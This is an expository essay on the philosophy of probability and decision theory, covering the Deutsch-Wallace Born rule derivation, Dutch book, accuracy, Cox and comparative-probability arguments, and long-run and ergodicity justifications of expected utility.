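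The squares enter because of how amplitudes divide when a branch splits. The old amplitude was about 0.82 and the two new ones add up to about 1.15, but the squares of the new amplitudes add up to exactly 2/3, which is the square of the old one. The total weight therefore stays the same when a branch splits.

A similar division works for any fractional weight, and fractions above and below an irrational weight can approximate it as closely as we like. Wallace then finds the player's utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, using weights in place of stated probabilities.

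### The axioms behind the proof

Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, sets out the full argument. Four axioms guarantee that enough acts are available, including erasures and splittings. The others concern rationality:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ordering | Preferences are complete and transitive. |
| Diachronic consistency | If the agent's successor in every branch will prefer one continuation to another, the agent prefers it now. |
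| Microstate indifference | The agent ignores microscopic differences that leave the large-scale situation the same. |
| Branching indifference | The agent doesn't care about branching that changes nobody's reward. |
| State supervenience | Preferences depend only on the physical states that acts produce, however one describes the acts. |
| Continuity | A small enough change to two acts does not reverse a strict preference between them. |

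Branching indifference is the most important assumption. It means the larger branch can be split without changing the bet's value, and the erasure argument also needs it because realistic ways of erasing a record themselves cause branching. Diachronic consistency then implies that if the successors are indifferent, so is the person placing the bet. Continuity matters much less and mainly rules out infinite and infinitesimal differences in utility.

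### Counting branches instead

The most obvious rival rule gives every branch the same probability, so each result of a two-result measurement always has probability 1/2. The argument for this rule is that each branch contains a complete person who can't feel the branch's weight, so the weight shouldn't affect the probability.

Wallace first argues that counting branches is inconsistent over time. Suppose a prize worth r goes to the successor who sees up. With two branches, the bet is worth r/2. If the winner then makes another two-way measurement, there are three branches, two with prizes, and the bet is worth 2r/3. So the bettor would pay to have the winner make a measurement that the winner doesn't care about. But someone who counts branches may reply that more winners are better, and that the winner ought to care. Ruling out this reply requires branching indifference, the axiom in dispute.

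Wallace's other argument is better. Branching happens everywhere, all the time, and isn't made up of separate events. How many branches there are depends on how finely one divides the possibilities and on how much leftover interference one tolerates. Even when that tolerance is already minute, lowering it by a tenth can change the count dramatically. He concludes that there isn't even an approximate number of branches, so a wish for more of them could never guide anyone's behaviour.

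This defeats simple branch counting, but it doesn't affect rules that don't count branches. The philosopher David Albert jokingly proposed multiplying each branch's weight by the agent's body mass, since there is more of the agent in some branches than in others. Wallace replies that this rule violates diachronic consistency, because an agent who doesn't care about dieting would want the future selves who win to gain weight and those who lose to slim, against those selves' own wishes.

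The philosopher Simon Saunders revived branch counting in 2021 in a version that assigns equal probabilities to branches of equal amplitude, and so agrees with the Born rule. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that this rule does not follow from the core postulates of quantum mechanics.

### Are the branches already probabilistic?

David Baker objected in 2007 that Deutsch and Wallace's derivation of the Born rule is circular. The derivation relies on bets, which require branches with people in them. Everettians explain branches by decoherence, in which air, light and other surroundings suppress interference between the parts of a quantum state. A little interference always remains. The obvious reason to neglect it is that its amplitude is tiny and it is therefore improbable, but that inference already uses the Born rule.

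Wallace answers that a small amplitude represents a small physical disturbance, whether or not it has anything to do with probability. Franklin (2023), in *Incoherent?*, supports this with the example of Hyperion, a moon of Saturn. Quantum mechanics predicts that, without decoherence, Hyperion's rotation would differ radically from its classical rotation within twenty years. Astronomers see it tumble chaotically, as classical mechanics predicts. This prediction is not statistical, and Franklin argues that physicists can drop the interference terms because those terms hardly affect the motion.

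Dawid and Thébault (2024), in *Decoherence and Probability*, object that a small number in an equation may reflect only how someone chose to write the equation. To know that the number stands for something negligible, one must already know what amplitudes imply for observation, and they think this requires at least a general notion of weighting possibilities.

Franklin admits that the argument would be circular if betting were the only reason to neglect small amplitudes. The best reply to Baker therefore gives the size of an amplitude a physical meaning before decision theory is applied. It seems reasonable to expect this of physics, but it means that decision theory does not explain the chances on its own.

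### Is it still a gamble?

Decision theorists wrote their axioms for people who don't know which outcome will happen. Under Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, someone betting on a measurement knows that every possible outcome will happen. Deutsch acknowledged that applying decision theory to this case is a substantive assumption.

One way to defend branching indifference is to say that the bettor should expect to become one of the successors without knowing which. The principle is then easy to accept, because it only says that extra uncertainty about things one doesn't care about makes no difference. Some Everettians find this kind of uncertainty incoherent, since the bettor may know the whole quantum state. They say instead that the bettor has several successors and must decide how to weigh their interests. Wallace thinks the proof works on this view too, because people in a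 single world also act for the sake of a future self, and having several future selves is no reason to care less about each.

But on that view, a bet looks like dividing goods among people. The philosopher Huw Price points out that a just ruler would not let one subject suffer badly for the benefit of the rest. Wallace replies that the bettor can express this concern by giving suffering a very low utility. A bettor who refuses to accept any suffering, however small the weight of its branch, violates continuity, like the person who will not risk death for money at any odds.

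This reply works if the bettor cares only about how badly each successor fares, but less well if the bettor also cares how the successors' fortunes compare. Buchak defended a similar concern with the whole spread of outcomes in ordinary gambles, and it is more natural here, where all the outcomes are real. Diachronic consistency rules out this concern because it requires the agent to judge each branch as the successor in that branch would. Wallace defends the axiom by arguing that people branch trillions of times a second and could not act at all if they were always in conflict with their future selves. But he accepts that someone who copied themselves just once and sent the copy to do something unpleasant would be callous rather than irrational.

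Mandolesi found the mathematics of Wallace's proof mostly correct, but concluded that the axioms are not reasonable enough to count as requirements of rationality. I would not call an egalitarian bettor irrational either, so I think the theorem shows what follows from one attractive way of caring about one's successors.

### What kind of derivation this is

Deutsch starts from premises in decision theory and quantum mechanics, none of which refers to probability, and deduces that a rational player bets as if the Born rule were true. He takes this to be what the rule means, which is close to Dai's view that probability has no meaning apart from decisions.

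Wallace takes chances to be branch weights, which exist whether or not anyone bets, and he uses the theorem to justify matching credences to them. Philosophers call the rule that credences should match known chances the Principal Principle. Most simply assume it, but Wallace thinks Everettians can prove it. Brown and Ben Porath (2020), in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, deny that the theorem justifies the principle. They also point out that the principle is empty for anyone who, like Deutsch, does not believe in chances apart from rational agents.

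On either reading, the numbers come from the quantum state, not from decision theory. Once decoherence has suppressed interference, they very nearly obey Kolmogorov's axioms, whatever anyone prefers. Wallace himself says that the core of the argument is symmetry rather than decision theory. Other physicists have tried to derive the Born rule without decision theory. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) describes a derivation by Sean Carroll and Charles Sebens that starts from an observer's uncertainty about which branch they are in, and *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) relies on how weights behave under finer descriptions. According to *Unified Quantum Dynamics* (2025), no derivation of the rule is generally accepted.

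The theorem also applies only to agents who already believe Everett's theory. People believe quantum mechanics largely because the frequencies they observe fit the Born rule, yet if Everett is right, some observers see frequencies that don't fit. Wallace replies that evidence can mislead an unlucky few in a single world too. If a government truthfully announces that it is watching one person in ten million, the five or six people in Britain who find themselves watched will reasonably conclude that it is lying. But dismissing the misled observers in Everett's theory as an unlucky few already assumes that their branches have little weight. Wallace's 2009 proof leaves open how betting probabilities bear on the evidence for quantum mechanics, so it does not remove the circularity that Dai described in 1998.

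## Can the laws of probability be justified without decision theory?

Savage's theorem supports the probability laws only for agents whose preferences satisfy his axioms. Other arguments that credences should obey these laws use less decision theory, and some use none. To compare them, we can use the example of someone who has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. These credences sum to 1.2, but Kolmogorov's axioms require them to sum to 1, because it will either rain or not.

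### The Dutch book

Suppose this person prices bets at their expected payoff. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents to them, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. They buy both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If both credences were 0.4 instead of 0.6, they would be willing to sell the two tickets for 80 cents and would then have to pay out $1.

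De Finetti proved that some Dutch book exists whenever the prices at which someone will both buy and sell $1 tickets violate the axioms. The proof takes the axioms in turn:

- A person with a credence of −0.1 in rain will pay someone 10 cents to take a ticket on rain, and then owes another $1 if it rains.
- A person whose credence in a certainty is below 1 will sell a ticket on it for less than $1, and the ticket always pays out. If the credence is above 1, they will buy the ticket for more than $1.
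- Suppose a person has credences of 0.4 that Bob is German, 0.2 that Bob is French, and 0.5 that Bob is one or the other. (Bob has only one nationality.) They will buy the first two tickets for 60 cents and sell the third for 50 cents. Whatever they collect on the first two they owe on the third, so they lose 10 cents.

Avoiding Dutch books is a reason to obey the axioms only if obeying them prevents Dutch books. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that if prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Each bet has an expected payoff of zero, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the whole set also has an expected payoff of zero. A set that was certain to lose would have a negative expected payoff. The result doesn't extend to infinite sets of bets, which can exploit someone who obeys these axioms but violates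 Kolmogorov's stronger rule for infinite sequences.

The theorem concerns prices, and drawing a conclusion about beliefs requires further assumptions. People don't generally price bets at their expected payoff. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and pays £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. The expected payoff is infinite, but few people would give everything they own to play. Ramsey's worry that a bet can change the opinion it is meant to reveal also applies. Even if you are confident that you will buy no bets today, you shouldn't pay 90 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if you buy none, because buying the ticket is itself buying a bet.

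Someone who does price bets this way may still never meet a clever bookmaker, or may refuse to bet. They may also profit. If they regard 60 cents as a fair price for each ticket, they will sell at that price too, and they gain 20 cents for certain if a customer buys both. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek restores the asymmetry between coherent credences, which obey the axioms, and incoherent ones by assuming that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. People with coherent credences can then also accept sure gains, such as buying both tickets for 80 cents, but only people with incoherent credences accept sure losses.

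Mathematical truths cause a different problem, because the axioms, as usually read, require these truths to have a probability of 1. But someone with no idea whether an unproved statement is true may reasonably have a credence of 0.5 in it, even though a bookmaker who knew the proof could exploit them. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to such statements, addresses this problem.

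The more basic objection is that losing money is different from having unreasonable beliefs. If an eccentric paid people to have a credence of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation, those credences would become profitable but no more reasonable.

### Wald's theorem and the price of staying dry

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved a result that covers decisions of all kinds. It concerns decision rules, which specify an act for each thing the agent might observe. Return to the first walker, for whom being dry and free is worth 10, carrying an umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, and count losses from 10. Suppose the walker sees a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not it is going to rain. If it rains, a walker who follows the forecast has a 0.8 chance of carrying the umbrella and a 0.2 chance of getting wet, for an average loss of (0.8 × 5) + (0.2 × 10) = 6. The other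 losses follow in the same way:

| Rule | Loss if it rains | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the forecast | 6 | 1 |
| Always leave the umbrella | 10 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | 9 | 4 |

Each rule can be plotted as a point, with its loss in rain on the horizontal axis and its loss in dry weather on the vertical axis. Choosing between rules at random gives the points between them, so the available rules fill a four-sided figure with the four non-random rules at its corners. A point lower and further to the left is better. Doing the opposite of the forecast is dominated, because following the forecast is better in both kinds of weather. The undominated rules lie on the two lower-left edges, which run from "always take" to "follow the forecast" and from there to "always leave".

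The slopes of these edges are trade-off rates. Someone who always takes the umbrella, instead of following the forecast, accepts 4 more units of loss in dry weather to avoid 1 unit in rain. That minimises expected loss only if rain is at least four times as likely as dry weather, which means a probability of at least 0.8. Always leaving the umbrella at home minimises expected loss only if the probability of rain is at most 0.2, and following the forecast does so from 0.2 to 0.8. Doing the opposite of the forecast is not the best choice at any probability of rain.

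Wald's complete class theorem generalises this. With finitely many states and acts, every undominated rule minimises expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states. The points better than an undominated point lie below it or to its left, in a region that doesn't overlap the figure, so a straight line through the point can separate the figure from the improvements. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states. Neither weight is negative, because a line that sloped upwards would cut into the region of improvements. Conversely, a rule that minimises expected loss is undominated if every state has a positive probability.

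The credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather are harmless when used as weights. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so adding 0.6 times the loss in rain to 0.6 times the loss in dry weather ranks the rules exactly as weights of 0.5 and 0.5 do. The buyer of the two tickets lost money by multiplying the $1 prize by 0.6 while counting the price in full. The price is due in both kinds of weather, so both weights apply to it. A ticket on rain that costs c dollars is then worth 0.6(1 − c) − 0.6c, which is positive only if c is below 0.5. Wald's theorem therefore shows that the states have non-negative weights, but scaling those weights to sum to 1 is a convention.

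The theorem assumes that losses are already numerical. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method could supply the numbers, but it takes probabilities as given. The forecast's 80% and the chances used for choosing at random are also given. Like Anscombe and Aumann's derivation, this one extends probabilities from undisputed cases to cases where someone might dispute them.

### Accuracy

One can also measure losses by distance from the truth. A true proposition has the value 1 and a false one 0, and the penalty for each credence is the square of its distance from the proposition's value. If it rains, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain have a total penalty of (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, and the total is the same if it doesn't rain.

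| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are more accurate whatever the weather. On a graph of the two credences, the truth is at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the pairs that sum to 1 lie on the line between those points. Moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it brings you closer to both ends.

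De Finetti noticed this, and in 1998 Joyce made it into an argument for probabilism. Joyce's theorem states that for any credences that violate the probability axioms, some credences that obey them are more accurate in every possible world. It holds for any measure of inaccuracy that meets these conditions:

- Inaccuracy is never negative, changes smoothly with the credences, and grows without limit as a credence does.
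- It depends only on the credences and on which propositions are true.
- Moving one credence closer to the truth, and leaving the rest alone, reduces it.
- Two sets of credences that miss the truth by the same amounts, proposition by proposition, are equally inaccurate.
- If two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate.
- If two sets are equally inaccurate, a mixture that leans towards one is as inaccurate as a mixture that leans equally far towards the other.

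The halfway condition is open to dispute. If we add the distances without squaring them, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 get a penalty of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 in either kind of weather. Credences of 0.4 and 0.4 get the same penalty, and so does the pair halfway between, 0.5 and 0.5. For any pair of credences between 0 and 1, the penalties in the two kinds of weather sum to 2, so no pair does better than another in both. Anyone who makes the argument needs a reason to reject this measure.

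One reason is that absolute error rewards exaggeration. A forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.6 minimises expected absolute error by announcing 1, but minimises expected squared error by announcing 0.6. A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters always expect their best score from announcing their actual credences. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) cites a proof that under any proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast scores worse than some particular coherent one whatever happens. But this reason already relies on probability. Calculating the forecaster's expected penalty uses a credence of 0.4 in no rain, so the test only shows whether a measure rewards honesty from people whose credences sum to 1.

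*Are language models rational?* (2024) applies Joyce's argument to AI. A model trained on text that contradicts itself may have a credence above 0.5 in both a claim and its negation, like the person in our example. The paper argues that if such a model aims at truth, it should obey the probability laws for the same reason a human should. Whether today's models would accept Dutch books is a separate, empirical question.

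### Is accuracy just another payoff?

Joyce called his argument nonpragmatic, but it has the structure of a decision. The possible credences are the acts, the weather is the state, and accuracy takes the place of utility. The rule against choosing a dominated option also comes from decision theory. Joyce's argument uses much less of that theory than Savage's. It doesn't require bets, money, the sure-thing principle or maximising an expected value. But it assumes that accuracy is the only thing that matters and that a number can measure it.

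The accuracy argument also assumes, as dominance reasoning usually does, that the choice does not affect the state of the world. Suppose a patient's confidence of recovery makes recovery more likely. If credences were chosen for their accuracy, the patient might have reason to become confident first in order to make that confidence accurate, which is not what people normally mean by believing on the evidence.

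Evidence causes trouble in ordinary cases too. Suppose our person knows that the chance of rain is 0.6. The evidence then supports credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but these are less accurate than 0.6 and 0.6 if the day turns out dry. The only coherent credences that are more accurate than the original pair whether or not it rains put rain between about 0.49 and 0.51, and the evidence counts against all of them. A defender of Joyce can reply that the theorem shows only that the original pair is flawed, and the evidence determines which credences should replace it.

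This reply treats dominance as a sign that something is wrong with the credences, not as a reason to choose other ones. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, had interpreted betting losses the same way. The argument concerns a "simple agent" who values only money and values each dollar equally. It has four steps.

1. If the agent's credences violate the axioms, some set of bets at matching odds will cost the agent money for certain.
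2. Because the agent cares only about money, each credence justifies the agent in regarding bets at the matching odds as fair.
3. Odds that make a sure loss possible are defective by the agent's own values.
4. If the agent's credences justify each of those odds, the credences are defective.

Simple agents don't exist, but Christensen thinks the fault lies in the credences, and that people with more ordinary values can have the same fault. His earlier paper *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996) describes agents with beliefs but no preferences. If one of them were more confident of P than of "P or Q", something would be wrong with its beliefs, even though it could never lose a bet.

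The fourth step needs the most scrutiny. Bets that are fair separately may not be fair together, because winning one prize can change how much another is worth. A second roast duck, for example, is worth less to someone who already has one. A simple agent doesn't have this problem, since the millionth dollar is worth as much to it as the first. In *Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments* (1997), the philosopher Patrick Maher still found arguments of this kind unconvincing, and held that Christensen's needed a further premise, that if two bets are each fair then so is their sum. Christensen answers that the argument concerns whole sets of bets and doesn't need this premise, but admits that the fourth step relies on a general intuition that beliefs should fit together.

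Someone who denies that credences must add up could also deny that fair prices must. This would be hard to defend in our example, because the person can see that the two tickets together are worth exactly $1 and still thinks that 60 cents is a fair price for each. With a dozen complicated bets, the person may be unable to see that their prices conflict, and it is less obvious that they have made a mistake.

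### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the probability laws without bets or penalties. Cox assumed that a credence is a real number that depends on what one takes as given, and made two further assumptions:

- The credence in a proposition's negation depends only on the credence in the proposition. For probabilities, the function is 1 − x.
- The credence in "rain and wind" depends only on the credence in rain and the credence in wind given rain. For probabilities, the function is multiplication.

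Cox concluded that if these functions are smooth enough, one can turn the credences into probabilities by relabeling them without changing their order.

This permits credences of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation. The person may write 0.6 where others write 1/2, as they would if they wrote every probability p as p^0.737. Elliott treated Zynda's scale of 9p + 1 in the same way. But suppose the person also has a credence of 0.6 that the home team will win and 0.4 that it won't. Cox's first assumption rules this out, because 0.6 is paired with 0.6 in one case and 0.4 in the other, so the credence in a negation depends on something besides the credence in the proposition.

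The main step of the proof concerns multiplication. Call the function for "and" F, and consider the credence in rain, wind and cold together. One can combine rain with wind first and then add cold, or combine wind with cold first and then add rain. If x is the credence in cold given rain and wind, y the credence in wind given rain, and z the credence in rain, then

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

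If this holds for all numbers and F is smooth enough, F must be multiplication on some scale. But the reasoning shows only that this holds for numbers that occur together as credences in this way, and an agent considering finitely many possibilities has finitely many credences.

Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, turned this gap into a counterexample. It has twelve possibilities in four groups of three, with weights that determine the credences. The table leaves out a factor common to each group:

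| Weights in the group | First, given the first two | First two, given the group | First, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F combines the second and third columns to give the fourth. All the entries are ordinary probabilities except the last, which Halpern reduced by a tiny amount. F can combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in two ways. Combining the last two first gives 5/19 (second row), and combining 3/5 with that gives (3 − δ)/19 (fourth row). Combining the first two first gives 3/11 (first row), and combining that with 11/19 gives 3/19 (third row). The answers differ, so no relabelling turns these credences into probabilities. Halpern proved that they nevertheless satisfy both of Cox's assumptions, with a smooth, increasing F.

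Given any fixed evidence, these credences obey all three of Kolmogorov's conditions. They violate only the ratio formula for conditional probability, and the violation can be made arbitrarily small. Halpern conjectures that any credences satisfying Cox's assumptions are close to probabilities in some sense.

Jeff Paris had already given a rigorous proof in 1994 by also assuming that credences come arbitrarily close to every combination of three values between 0 and 1. This assumption requires infinitely many possibilities and, as *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (2026) points out, excludes a single coin toss. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, considers ways around this. One is to add endless tosses of a fair coin to the possibilities, as Savage did. Another is to suppose that the same functions apply across infinitely many finite problems. A third is to assume that the equation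 for F holds for all numbers, along with similar equations for negation. Halpern acknowledges that Cox assumed this about F, but finds it hard to see why credences that nobody has should obey any equation. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) starts from different requirements and obtains probabilities for finite problems.

Cox's assumptions also include ordinary logic, with its law that every proposition is either true or false. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) credits the philosopher Mark Colyvan with pointing out that the theorem can fail in logics without that law. Treating credences as real numbers also implies that any two propositions can be compared in likelihood, which is a completeness assumption about belief instead of preference.

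### More likely than

De Finetti suggested starting from comparisons, such as someone's judgment that rain is more likely than snow, instead of numbers. Savage inferred these comparisons from preferences between bets, but one can also treat them as basic. De Finetti's conditions are that the comparisons are complete and transitive, that a certainty is more likely than an impossibility, that nothing is less likely than an impossibility, and that a comparison stays the same when a possibility that overlaps neither side is added to both.

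If credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain mean only that the person finds the two equally likely, these conditions allow them, and the matching probabilities are 1/2 and 1/2. But the conditions don't allow the person to find each of them more likely than heads on a fair coin. If the person finds rain more likely than heads, we can remove the case the two share, rain with heads, and the person must find rain with tails more likely than no rain with heads. Adding no rain with tails to both sides then makes tails more likely than no rain. Since heads is as likely as tails, the person can't also find no rain more likely than heads.

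Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg's five-state ranking shows that these conditions do not guarantee a matching probability function. At its core are four comparisons, which van Eijck and Renne (2014), in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*, set out. Suppose exactly one of five runners, A to E, will win a race, and someone makes these judgements:

| Less likely to include the winner | More likely to include the winner |
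|---|---|
| C | A or B |
| B or D | A or C |
| A or E | B or C |
| A, B or C | D or E |

One can extend these judgements to a full ranking that meets all of de Finetti's conditions, but no assignment of probabilities agrees with them. A, B and C each appear twice in each column, and D and E appear once in each, so the probabilities in the two columns would have the same total. But every entry on the left is supposed to be less probable than the one beside it, which would make the left total smaller. The closest one can get is to turn the judgements into ties, for example by giving A and B a probability of 1/8 each and the others 1/4 each.

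Five is the smallest number of possibilities for which this can happen. *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) adds that with five, some probability function always avoids reversing any comparison, although it may turn some into ties. With six, there may be no such function.

Bets can be used to explain what is wrong with the runner judgements. Someone who holds $1 tickets on the four entries on the left would pay a little to swap each for the ticket on its right. After four swaps, their new tickets together pay exactly what the old ones did, but they have lost the money they paid to swap. Without bets, one needs a stronger condition, which the logician Dana Scott put into a simple form in 1964. Suppose the propositions on two lists are paired off, and the same number are true on each list however things turn out. Then the propositions on one list can't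 all be at least as likely as their partners on the other, with at least one of them more likely.

Scott's condition is exactly what is missing in the finite case, but it is less obvious than de Finetti's. It covers lists of every length, and *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) explains that no finite number of axioms can replace it. As the number of possibilities grows, some rankings satisfy the condition for all lists up to a given length but violate it for a longer one. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports that many people struggle to accept such a complicated condition as a basic norm of rationality.

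When several probability functions fit the same comparisons, a decision can depend on which one is right. In an example from Elliott's *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, someone who knows only that they find p more likely than not must choose between $1 if p is true and $2 if it is false. If dollars measure utility, they should take the first gamble only if their credence in p is above 2/3, and the comparison doesn't settle whether it is. Comparing p with the outcomes of Savage's coin tosses would narrow the range of possible credences.

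### Which laws each argument supports

| Argument | What it supports | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch book | All three axioms, with finite additivity | Credences justify prices, and the fair prices of separate bets add up |
| Complete class theorem | Non-negative weights on states, which one may scale to sum to 1 | Numerical losses, some known chances, and no dominated strategies |
| Accuracy | All three axioms, with finite additivity | A suitable measure of inaccuracy, and no dominated credences |
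| Cox's theorem | The rules for negation and conjunction, after relabelling | Real-valued credences, the functions for "not" and "and", and enough possibilities or extra equations |
| Comparative belief | At least one probability function that fits the comparisons | Completeness, the rest of de Finetti's conditions and Scott's condition |

Cox's theorem and the comparative argument don't involve choice, so the laws of probability can be supported without decision theory. But neither argument rules out credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, taken on their own, because both constrain only how credences relate to one another and don't fix the numerical scale. The Dutch book and accuracy arguments do rule them out, because they specify what a credence is for, which is guiding betting prices in the first argument and estimating the truth in the second. An estimate of the truth seems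 closer to what someone wants when they wonder whether it will rain, and the accuracy argument requires only one part of decision theory, the rule against dominated options.

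## Can a rule for choosing be derived from probability theory?

A rule for choosing can't be derived from probabilities alone, because it also needs some information about what each person wants. Suppose two people both have a credence of 0.6 in rain, but one wants to stay dry and the other wants to get soaked. The first should take an umbrella and the second should leave it at home. Any rule based only on their probabilities would have to prescribe the same choice for both.

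Utilities supply that information, but they don't determine how to choose. Someone with a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome could maximise expected utility, pick the act whose worst outcome is least bad, or use Buchak's risk-weighted formula. All three are consistent with Kolmogorov's axioms. Singling out expected utility requires a further premise that connects probabilities and utilities to choice.

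### The long run

One well-known argument gets this premise from the law of large numbers, a theorem of probability theory. Suppose a ticket costs 40p and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads, so its expected profit is 10p. A regular buyer fails to make a profit only if at most 40% of the tosses land heads. Schwarz, in *Risk*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, calculates that the probability of this is 0.377 over ten tosses, 0.028 over 100 and less than one in a million over 1,000. Similar results hold for a series of different decisions if the states are independent and the stakes aren't too extreme, so people who always maximise expected utility will very probably end up with more total utility than people who don't.

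Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, objects that a good series of choices can include bad ones, so the merits of the series don't automatically carry over to each choice. A finite series is also still a gamble, because every bet in it could lose. Someone who prefers the series anyway must weigh a high probability of a good total against a low probability of a bad one, which is what the expected utility rule was supposed to explain.

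A rule of preferring whatever is almost certain to turn out better can favor gambles with negative expected utility. For example, suppose a gamble has a 99.9% chance of gaining 1 unit of utility and a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000. Someone who takes it ten times has a 99% chance of coming out ahead, but each gamble has an expected utility of about −9.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives a version of the argument that applies to finite series and does not need the qualifier "very probably". It assumes that predictions are calibrated, meaning that they add up to the number of events that occur. For example, if 50 days each have a rain forecast of 0.2, it rains on ten of them. Suppose a walker loses 3 units of utility by getting wet and 1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Carrying the umbrella then has the higher expected utility whenever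 the forecast is above 0.25. Suppose also that 50 days have a forecast of 0.2, 50 have a forecast of 0.6, and both sets of forecasts are calibrated.

| Policy | Days wet | Dry days with umbrella | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it when the forecast is 0.6 | 10 | 20 | −50 |
| Always carry it | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| Never carry it | 40 | 0 | −120 |

These actual totals equal the sums of the daily expected utilities, so the policy that maximises expected utility each day gives the highest total of the three.

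It is now uncertain whether the forecasts will be calibrated. Höltgen proves that most large samples of predictions are about as well calibrated as the whole set they come from. If the average error in the whole set is 0.2, at most about 0.4% of samples of 500 have an average error below 0.05. But to infer that a good record will continue, the walker must assume that past days are a fair sample, which makes the inference circular in the way Dai describes. The result also matters only to someone who cares about the total. Höltgen notes that a walker who cared only about the worst day would carry the umbrella whenever the forecast was above zero.

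### A bet that grows on average and usually shrinks

The long-run argument also assumes that the results of separate choices add up, but the results of financial choices often multiply instead. In 2016 the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann described a bet on a fair coin that adds 50% to the stake on heads and takes away 40% on tails. The mean result is a 5% gain.

Suppose someone starts with $100 and stakes everything each round. After two rounds they have $225, $90, $90 or $36, each with probability 1/4. The mean is $110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. One head and one tail multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in a typical run the money shrinks by about 5% a round. After 100 rounds the mean is about $13,150 and the median is about 52 cents, because a few very large outcomes pull up the mean.

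*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents trained on this game with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. They did better than a policy of staking everything, but still finished with less than they started with.

Expected utility theory does not require anyone to take the bet. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) argues that the puzzle comes from confusing money with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, staking everything on one round changes utility by (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2 ≈ −0.053 on average, so the bettor refuses, as Collins points out in *Ergodicity economics*. The same bettor would stake a quarter of their money each round, which makes it grow by about 0.6% a round in a typical run.

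Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, so the long-run argument works for this bettor, but not for someone whose utility is proportional to money. That person maximizes expected utility by staking everything every time, although this will almost certainly leave them with next to nothing if they play for long enough.

How the bets are arranged matters too. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) points out that someone who makes many separate bets side by side can expect a total gain close to 5%, and that whether to accept a single flip depends on the decisions one expects to face later. In a similar example from Schwarz, a startup has a 20% chance of returning ten times the investment and otherwise returns nothing. An investor who puts a fresh £100,000 into such a startup every year for ten years has an 89% chance of doing at least as well as by saving the money. An investor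 who keeps reinvesting everything has about one chance in ten million of avoiding bankruptcy.

### Moving benefits between equally likely states

Other arguments apply to a single choice. Carlsmith, in *On expected utility, part 2*, compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Suppose the gamble is a draw from an urn of 100 numbered balls, and all 1,000 people live if ball 1 comes up. Saving Bob, one of the 1,000, on ball 2 instead would be no better or worse, because the two balls are equally likely. We can then move Sally to ball 3, and carry on until each ball saves ten people. The original gamble is therefore as good as saving ten people for certain, which is better than saving one.

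Carlsmith admits that using lives makes the argument easy, because they come in equal units. Someone choosing between taking a walk and guarding the garden from deer has to decide how many walks the garden is worth, and the expected utility rule doesn't help with that.

Easwaran turns this kind of reasoning into a general theory. Reversing Savage's order, Easwaran starts with probabilities and utilities, and derives the preferences an agent ought to have from three rules:

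- Dominance: prefer an act that gives a better outcome in every state.
- Correspondence: be indifferent between acts that give the same outcomes in equally probable states. A prize on heads is as good as the same prize on tails.
- Trade-off: be indifferent between two acts if one is better by some amount in certain states and worse by the same amount in equally probable states.

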